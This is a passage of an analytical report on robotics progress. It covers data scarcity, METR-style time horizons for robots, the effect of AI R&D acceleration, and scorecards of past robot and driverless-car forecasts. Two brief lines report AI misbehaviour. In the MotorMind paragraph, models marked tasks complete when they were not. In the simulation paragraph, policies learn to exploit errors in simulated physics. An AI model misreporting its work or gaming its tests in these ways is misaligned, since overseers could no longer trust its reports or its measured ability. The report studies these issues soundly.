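The amount of robot data, the other side of the comparison, has changed faster. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a reply to Goldberg's argument, cites the 10,000 hours of data used to train Physical Intelligence's π0, which is consistent with his figure of one year. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data within a year. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of data from parcel-sorting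 machines.

| Collection | Hours | Years, round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| NVIDIA's EgoScale, human video | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Scale AI, mixed robotics data | Over 100,000 | Over 11 |
| Ambi Robotics, sorting machines | About 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist's GEN-0, human handling | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist's GEN-1, wearable devices | About 500,000 | 57 |
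| Goldberg's estimate for language and images | About 876 million | 100,000 |

If recordings of people count, the gap had shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750 by April 2026. In late 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data per year. Collecting 100,000 years of data would take nearly 1,700 years at that constant rate, but about 11 years if the rate doubled every year. Goldberg's remark that general-purpose robots would arrive in 100,000 years "at current data-collection rates" illustrated the size of the gap, and the estimate depends heavily on how fast data collection grows.

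It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg thinks they may need more. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes language as a one-dimensional string of words, drawn from about 20,000 common ones, while a hand moves in 20 or more dimensions at once. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Comparing hours of robot recordings with the time it would take to read a language model's training text can show that robot data is scarce, but not how much would be enough. Most possible movements are useless, and a model only has to learn the useful ones. VLAs also start with some of what language models have learned from the web. A robot that does a few jobs well would be valuable even if its training data weren't as broad as the internet. An hour of recording can also hold more data than an hour of reading. At 100 movement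 commands a second, it contains 360,000 commands as well as video, although neighbouring commands are nearly identical.

### Where more robot data could come from

Online video is the largest untapped source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but doubts that software can recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. The NVIDIA team's results suggest that the movements need not be precise, because robots improved with more hours of video even though the estimates of hand position were noisy. However, the team used first-person recordings in which the hands are usually in view, so its results may not carry over to ordinary YouTube videos. Finger movements also mattered, since models that learned only wrist movements did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon.

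Wearable recorders avoid much of this problem by measuring the hand directly. They are cheaper than robots, and people wearing them work at normal speed, whereas teleoperators tend to be slow because they can't feel what the robot touches. Generalist's results are the best evidence for this approach. But a person's hand differs from a robot's, so each new robot still needs some data of its own.

Simulation can produce data as fast as a company can buy computing power. Goldberg accepts that it works well for flying, walking and even backflips. He considers it unreliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny deformations are hard to model and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The reply to his article lists simulation and larger robot fleets among the ways to shorten the wait. In a more modest use of simulation, GEN-1.5 carried out some real tasks after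 a single demonstration recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years. A machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Such robots combine learned control with conventional engineering, in which separate, testable programs plan the movements. This makes them reliable enough to sell before anyone has enough data for a general-purpose robot, and they can then learn related skills such as stacking.

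Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence also expects working robots to supply the data, but thinks general-purpose ones can do so sooner. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* describes his view that general-purpose robots are close to a "self-improvement flywheel", in which the data they collect at work makes them better, which leads to more work.

The study by Lin and colleagues suggests a limit to the narrower version of this plan. If extra demonstrations in one place soon stop helping, a robot will learn much less about kitchens from 22 years of parcel sorting than from the same number of hours spread over thousands of homes. Robots in many homes would supply that variety, but they must first be good enough for people to want them. Today's scaling laws also can't predict how quickly deployed robots would improve from the data they collect. *Teach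 and Grow* (2026) points out that these laws mostly describe how a model improves before deployment, not how a robot builds up skills from its own work.

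## Comparing the speed of progress in robots and language models

A scaling law relates a model's error to the amount of training data, so forecasters can't use it on its own to predict how much better robots will be next year. For language models, the best-known measure of progress over time is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed this measure for software work, and it is much harder to apply to robots.

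### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
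3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 35% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take a person about 97 minutes. On the same curve it would reach 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

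An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

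### The software trend in late 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, estimates that the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. It estimates the horizon's doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

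The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the older data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

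Some doublings of the time horizon are also much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend applies mainly to tasks whose results a program can check. These tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward. METR's update added tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The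 missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

Language models' time horizons on ordinary work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their own companies' models. The models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam obtained those estimates by converting another index of AI ability into time horizons, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. But *How good are Fable 5.2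 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks. A robot's record in unfamiliar homes should be compared with figures like these rather than with a week-long horizon on tidy software problems.

### What the driving figure measures

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to nine benchmarks. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving system was the slowest to improve, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

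METR could not time people on a set of driving tasks, so it used reports from Tesla owners. A public website collects the distance they cover between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes back control. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance into time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a version of the software averages 90 miles between disengagements, the 45 city miles take 90 minutes and the 45 highway miles take 45 minutes, for a total of 135 minutes. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/135), which falls to 50% at 135 × ln 2, or about 94 minutes.

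METR acknowledges that owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. A driver may also take over out of caution when the car would have driven safely without help. Tesla is also a questionable proxy for the whole field, since METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says driverless vehicles are already in use on a mass scale, an exception to robots' difficulties in unstructured settings.

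A deeper problem is that the driving figure is a failure rate expressed in minutes. Under METR's rules for software, solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long drive is similar, because the second hour is rarely harder than the first. The figure of 0.6 doublings a year means that disengagements per hour fell by about a third each year.

The estimated horizon of DYNA's napkin-folding robot depends heavily on the choice of method. The robot failed about five times in 24 hours, or once every 4.8 hours, so the driving method would give it a horizon of about 3.3 hours. The software method treats each napkin as a separate task of less than two minutes, and the robot's record provides no evidence about longer tasks.

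### What a robot time horizon would need

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for robots that handle objects. METR included one manipulation benchmark, RLBench, in its comparison but drew no conclusions about manipulation. It assumed that a person would take as long to do each task as the recorded demonstration lasts, and it had no success rates for individual tasks. RLBench is also becoming too easy to measure further progress. By early 2026 the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

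A proper measurement would need tasks ranging from seconds to hours, a fixed amount of training data per task, the same tasks year after year, and a rule for timing people. METR generally gives its professionals the same tools as the AI model, which for a robot would mean working through its cameras and grippers. That takes longer than working by hand, so it would make the robot's horizon look longer. An employer, however, cares about the time by hand. The speed of the test can also vary. In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on acting at the right moment, people controlled a simulated arm at full speed and at a tenth and a hundredth of that speed.

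The BEHAVIOR Challenge comes closest, because it has recorded human completion times and 50 tasks that appeared in both 2025 and 2026. The best public success rate in 2025 was 14.4%, on tasks that took a human operator about seven minutes on average. With METR's β of 0.6, this gives a horizon of about 54 seconds. The best published success rate for 2026 was 45.4%, on tasks averaging just under six minutes, which gives a horizon of about 4.7 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about 2.4 times in a year.

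That estimate is very rough. It uses results from a simulator, treats every task as having the average length, and compares two years in which the contest's rules and tasks differed. It also depends on β, which nobody has measured for household chores. If β were 0.3, the 2025 horizon would be about seven seconds and the increase about five doublings. The team that tested its old and new entries on the same 50 tasks, also in a simulator, saw a much smaller improvement.

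### Why length may be a poor guide to difficulty

The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found this link strong in competitive programming but weak in questions about videos, probably because a question about a long video doesn't require more reasoning steps than one about a short video. METR advises against calculating a horizon when the link is too weak.

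Many manual jobs may have the same problem. Inserting a key takes a person a few seconds, partly because their fingers can feel when the key touches the edge of the lock. On RoboDojo, many policies failed to line up a key, but π0.5 often managed to stack bowls, which takes longer.

Two sets of real-robot tests found no simple link between duration and success. In *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026), a three-armed robot succeeded in 19 of 25 trials on the quickest of six tasks, which took 52 seconds, but in all 25 on two tasks that took 56 and 63 seconds. Its worst result, 17 of 25, was on the slowest task, hanging up a towel. In *RePace* (2026), the quickest of three tasks had the lowest success rate. These times are how long the robots themselves took. The slowest task in each study took at most about three times as long as the quickest, so a link might still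 appear over a range from seconds to hours. The results on long household tasks suggest it would, because more steps bring more chances to fail. But if tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, the horizon will depend mostly on which tasks the evaluators pick.

Speeding up a robot's movements can make it fail, whereas a program gives the same result on a faster computer. Faster movements change the forces on an object and leave less time to correct a mistake. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), a robot carried out learned movements at three times their normal speed. Its success at an insertion task stayed at 19 of 20, but its success at a task with tape fell from 19 of 20 to 5 of 20.

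### From one minute to eight hours

Suppose, despite these problems, that a robot has a 50% horizon of one minute. Eight hours is 480 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂ 480, or about 8.9, doublings. The table uses two speeds of progress from software and the speed of progress of Tesla's driving system. Its last two rows extend the calculation to 99% reliability, using the curve with β = 0.6.

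| From a one-minute task at 50% success to | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 7 months | 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-hour task at 50% | 8.9 | 3.0 years | 5.2 years | 14.8 years |
| A one-minute task at 99% | 7.7 | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 12.8 years |
| An eight-hour task at 99% | 16.6 | 5.5 years | 9.7 years | 27.6 years |

The forecast changes by a factor of five depending on the assumed speed of progress, so choosing the software trend largely determines the result. The middle row matters most for paid work. A robot that moves totes all day repeats the same one-minute task hundreds of times, so it needs reliability far more than the ability to do long tasks.

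Robots trained on a single task can improve at it much faster than the table suggests. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the average success rate of Generalist's models on three tasks rose from 64% to 99%. On the same curve, that would be 6.7 doublings in five months. Generalist chose those tasks and trained for them, so the result is only weak evidence of how fast a robot's general ability grows.

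### Why robots have improved more slowly

The oldest explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that a computer can match adults on an intelligence test more easily than it can match a one-year-old's perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed it in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and attributed it to evolution. Animals have been refining their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people do the hardest parts of physical work without noticing them.

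The paradox helps explain why robots can fail at tasks that take a person seconds. It explains slow improvement less well, because a field can start far behind and still advance quickly. In METR's comparison, computer use was about two years behind software and mathematics but improved at a similar rate.

Slow physical trials are a better explanation for the difference in speed. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A robot working at human speed would need at least 1,488 hours, or 62 days around the clock, to test a single policy on 31 tasks of that length with six attempts at each. A software developer can run that many attempts at once on many computers. *IronMind* (2026), which describes a model for humanoids, gives slow and potentially dangerous trials as a reason for doing much of its testing without the robot. Robots can practise in parallel too, but this is expensive.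 Google built, and later closed, what Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* calls an "arm farm", where robots attempted problems around the clock.

Checking a robot's results also takes longer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Whether a shirt is folded is much clearer than whether a research idea is good, but outside a simulator somebody usually has to look at the shirt and then unfold it for the next attempt. This adds to the shortage of robot recordings.

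The need for high reliability explains robots' slow deployment better than it explains their slow progress in ability. METR's time horizons for driving and software are both measured at 50% success, so a stricter standard for cars can't account for the gap between them. Reliability does affect how useful a given horizon is, because a programmer can test a model's code and discard it if it fails, whereas a robot's failed attempt may break a glass.

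Hardware seems to be a smaller obstacle for many tasks, since teleoperators completed all of RoboDojo's real-world trials with the same arms the policies used. Epoch AI estimates that robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, but some of that slowness comes from the training data. *RePace* sped up the slow parts of the demonstrations before training. The average time to stack cups fell from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, with one fewer success in 32 trials. Hardware may matter much more for tasks that need a sense of touch or strong, delicate fingers.

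### Whether AI progress will speed up robotics

There is already good evidence that robots benefit from better language models. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, the best learned policy completed 8.8% of trials in July, and by the end of October a system built on GPT-6 Astra completed 85.0%. On the benchmark's real tasks, the best result rose only from 12.8% to 33.9%, and a learned policy achieved the higher score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's distinction helps explain the difference. A simulator can check every attempt, reset the scene and pause while the model computes its next action, which makes a physical task almost as convenient for AI developers as a programming problem.

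More time to think does not always help. *MotorMind* (2026) tested general vision-language models that controlled a robot without any robot training. The models succeeded 66.7% of the time with a five-minute limit per task and 60.0% with a one-hour limit. Extra time can't correct cases where a model marked a task complete when it wasn't, which sometimes happened.

Better simulation could reduce the delay caused by physical trials. Simulators based on video models already rank some policies in nearly the same order as real tests. Training a policy in these simulators is harder than evaluating one, because the policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Better simulation will probably help first with tasks that involve simple contact, such as moving boxes, and later with tasks like threading a cable.

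The boldest case for acceleration relies on AI systems that do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

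If robotics got the same doubling of speed, the 15 years in the table would shrink to about seven and a half. Whether it can depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes on collecting demonstrations, resetting scenes and running trials, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (p + (1 − p)/k).

If physical work takes half of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. The speedup is 3.6 times if the physical share is 20%, and only 1.2 times if it is 80%. AI researchers could increase these speedups by finding methods that need fewer demonstrations and trials, as GEN-1.5's learning from a single demonstration suggests. The physical share is therefore more useful to track than the speed at which AI writes robot software.

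Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that physical tasks will be automated after cognitive ones and that the resulting growth will start more slowly. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, and fully autonomous robot factories come later. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour could eventually double within days or weeks. For that to happen, robots would have to do nearly all the work of making more robots, which is far beyond anything they have done in a factory so far.

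Manufacturing would limit the effect of even a sudden leap in robots' abilities. A company can release a better language model to millions of users at once, but robots are physical objects, as *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out. Until manufacturers build more factories and parts, a better control program can do only as much work as the existing robots allow.

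## How past forecasts of robots turned out

For years, company leaders, analysts and researchers have forecast how many robots there will be and what they will be able to do. The dates for many of those forecasts have now passed. Comparing the forecasts with what happened can help a forecaster judge which kinds tend to be too high and which too low.

### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, people need a date and a result that an outsider can check. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022) reports that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would eventually make millions of its Optimus humanoids for less than $20,000 each. That forecast has no deadline, so it can't turn out false. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would build several thousand that year, a forecast people could check once the year ended.

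For a number, the simplest measure of error is the ratio between the forecast and the result. For a date, it is the gap in years. The two can give very different impressions in a fast-growing market. If output grows by a factor g each year, a forecast that is too high by a factor k is early by

years = log k / log g.

A forecast nine times too high is only two years early if output triples every year, but 12 years early if output grows by 20% a year.

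For a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)², summed over N questions

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The example below uses real outcomes, but the three forecasters and their probabilities are invented.

| Question, asked in January 2025 | Outcome | Enthusiast | Sceptic | Third forecaster |
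|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla build 3,000 Optimus robots in 2025? | No | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Will Waymo open in two more US cities in 2025? | Yes | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Will makers ship 10,000 humanoids in 2025? | Yes | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Brier score | | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic did no better than someone answering 50% each time, mainly because each made one confident mistake. The third forecaster was less confident but distinguished the likely events from the unlikely one. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck, so a real comparison needs dozens.

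### Forecasts that have come due

Fortune (2022) and Morris (2024) reported early targets for Optimus. Steiner (2025), in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*, published a transcript of the call on which Musk gave the figure for 2025. Two Electrek articles, *Elon Musk’s top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn’t happen* and *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026), compare later claims with results. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* presents a forecast from the research firm Interact Analysis. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviewed his own predictions and tracked Waymo's promises.

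| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, by June 2022 | Optimus on sale as early as 2023 | Tesla now expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | About four years too optimistic | Fortune |
| Musk, April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | No material use in January 2026 | Over a year too optimistic | Morris |
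| Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built in 2025 | About 1,000 at most | At least three times too high | Steiner |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | About 30 | 17 times too high | Electrek |
| Musk, January 2026 | No significant Optimus production until about the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week by August | A few months too pessimistic | Electrek |
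| Waymo, for 2025 | Taxi service in Austin and Atlanta | Both opened | None | Brooks |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in their area, in 2032 at the earliest | A similar service in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help | Up to eight years too pessimistic | Brooks |
| Interact Analysis, April 2025 | Just over 40,000 humanoids shipped in 2032 | Over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 | Up to six years too pessimistic | RoboticsTomorrow |

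The errors run in both directions, and one company appears in most of the optimistic rows.

### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Tesla has not published how many robots it built in 2025, and outside estimates differ. Verdict cites a report that put production in the hundreds. Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had made close to 1,000 and bought parts for 1,200 before it halted production. Electrek saw no evidence of even hundreds. Even the highest estimate is well below the "several thousand" that Musk expected. He had also mentioned an internal plan for 10,000 but said Tesla would probably miss it, so it would be unfair to score his forecast against that figure.

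In January 2026 Musk was more cautious, warning that early production would be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026). Output then rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). If Tesla kept up 300 a week from August through November, it built about 5,000 in those four months. Tesla may therefore have reached the number Musk expected for 2025 about a year late.

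Useful work has not caught up in the same way. Lambert reports that Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. They also aren't the version Tesla plans to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards.

Between June 2022 and October 2026, Tesla's target date for selling Optimus robots to other companies slipped by about four years. In June 2022 the promised wait was at most 19 months. In April 2024 Musk expected outside deliveries in 2025, and three months later he hoped for 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that in October 2026 Musk gave a date around the end of 2027. That is a wait of about 14 months, five months shorter than the one promised more than four years earlier. Musk said that the hands, the AI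 and the robot's durability all still need work, and that the robot must not wear out after a month of use.

*Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that Musk repeated the date in December without saying how many robots "at scale" means, which makes the new promise harder to score than the one for 2025.

### Shipment forecasts that were too low

In 2025, Interact Analysis published three scenarios for humanoid robots, and in all of them growth rose sharply only from 2029. Makers shipped at least 13,000 humanoids in 2025, and may ship more in 2026 than the firm's middle scenario forecast for 2032.

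The error may be smaller than six years, because Interact Analysis may have meant a narrower market. It estimated potential demand from jobs in warehouses, factories, services and homes. By Counterpoint's figures, only about 8,200 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to service work, factories and warehouses. That is a rate of about 16,000 a year, still far below 40,000.

The price also suggests that the robots differ from those Interact Analysis expected. Its forecast of $2 billion in sales implies about $50,000 per robot, while IDC's figures for early 2026 imply just under $30,000. Part of the surprise is that makers found buyers for large numbers of small, cheap humanoids.

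Morgan Stanley also raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026, from 28,000 to 50,000, in the middle of that year (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). IDC counted about 19,000 sold to customers in China in the first half, two-thirds of the bank's old forecast for the whole year. The final total isn't known yet, but 28,000 was almost certainly too low. The new forecast should be scored separately, because predicting a year's total is much easier when half the year is over.

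### Do forecasters underestimate units and leaders overestimate work?

Outside forecasters seem to underestimate how many robots will ship, while company leaders seem to overestimate how much useful work robots will do by themselves. Because the two groups usually forecast different things, the errors could come from who made the forecast or from what it was about. Only cases where both groups forecast the same thing can separate these explanations.

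Musk's figure for the number of robots in 2025 was too high, but UBTECH's original target of 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots for 2026 was probably too low. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that UBTECH had shipped about 4,200 humanoids by the end of September, though some of these may be other models.

Outsiders have also been too optimistic about when robots will do useful work. Even Brooks, who has a reputation as a pessimist, now thinks that robots able to deliver parcels to the door or help elderly people out of bed will take much longer than he expected in 2018. Robots seem to take longer than forecast to do useful work in unpredictable places, whoever makes the forecast.

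Not all company leaders exaggerate. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which several heads of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

Two forecasts therefore give some support to the first half of the hypothesis, but the second half relies too heavily on Musk's forecasts. The evidence better supports the claim that companies have found it easier to ship robots than to get them to do useful work.

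### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He reviews them every January and plans to continue until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050. After eight years he concluded that the predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. In mid-2026 he gave early verdicts on seven more predictions due by 2028, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

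| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress on jointed hands, much better suction grippers |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 at the earliest | None yet |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 at the earliest | "In real danger" |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 at the earliest | Will take much longer |
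| Laboratory demonstration of delivery from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 at the earliest | None yet |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 at the earliest | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

A "no earlier than" prediction is a weak test of skill, because it can only fail if the event happens early. Someone who said in 2018 that nothing would happen before 2100 would have a perfect record so far. Brooks partly acknowledges this when he expects to mark two predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong", although he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are more informative. For example, Brooks predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would be generally recognised between 2023 and 2027. Language models fitted that prediction in 2023, though he had not known what it would be.

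Brooks also scores his own forecasts, and the score can depend on how he defines a term. By 2024 Waymo offered a service in San Francisco that looked much like the one he had expected in 2032 at the earliest. He classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss, because in 2018 "driverless" meant that no person would help the car remotely. A passenger who only wants a ride could reasonably say that he was eight years too pessimistic.

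He admits other misses, such as not foreseeing how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. His January 2026 account of humanoids was too harsh in places. He wrote that the robots many chief executives were making promises about had shown no practical work, although Figure's robots had already loaded more than 90,000 parts at BMW. He also wrote that their batteries lasted minutes, but Digit runs for about four hours.

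His newer prediction, that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036, will be hard to score. A predicted success rate on a named set of tasks would be easier to check.

### Driverless cars as a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. Driverless cars are the obvious reference class for robots, because both have to sense their surroundings and act among people, and companies promised both within a few years.

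Predictions about self-driving cars have a very poor record. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true by then. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis operating by 2020, as Verdict reports. In July 2025 he expected autonomous rides to be available to about half the US population by the end of that year. Even with a deadline only two months away, his forecast of 500 robotaxis in Austin was far too high. In November he cut it to about 60, which was still twice the real number, and the cars in service needed safety monitors inside them.

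Waymo nevertheless built a large service, with an estimated 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The technology arrived late, as a taxi fleet in chosen cities with remote staff to help, rather than as the private car that many executives had promised would drive itself anywhere.

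Rare situations still cause trouble at this scale. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at some dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides after several safety incidents. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

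These lessons apply best to homes, which are as full of people and unusual situations as streets. Like Waymo's cars, household robots may depend on remote staff.

Robots should take on narrow factory and warehouse jobs sooner than the history of driverless cars suggests, and they already do some of them. A driverless taxi has to be extremely reliable before it can carry its first passenger, because a single mistake can kill someone. But a robot that folds towels behind a barrier can start paid work once it folds 99% of them correctly, since a person can refold the rest.

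General-purpose robots are harder to develop than self-driving cars for other reasons too. Driving is one job with three main controls (steering, power and brakes), while a general-purpose robot has to do many jobs, and Brooks says a humanoid has around 80 joints. Tesla's cars collect data as customers drive them, but Tesla has no such fleet of robots. Lambert reports that it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy".

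The driverless car promises of the 2010s also came before today's language models, which have already raised robots' scores in simulation, so robots may not face the same delay. The comparison includes very few companies, and their results differed. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, which had led the field, in December 2024, while Waymo opened in the cities it had promised. For a forecast about one robot maker, that maker's own record of meeting its dates may be a better guide than the industry average.

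### Why forecasts of AI software were mostly too low

Sceptics have looked right about robots, which have progressed slowly, but the same scepticism would have led to large errors about AI software. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic.

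Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

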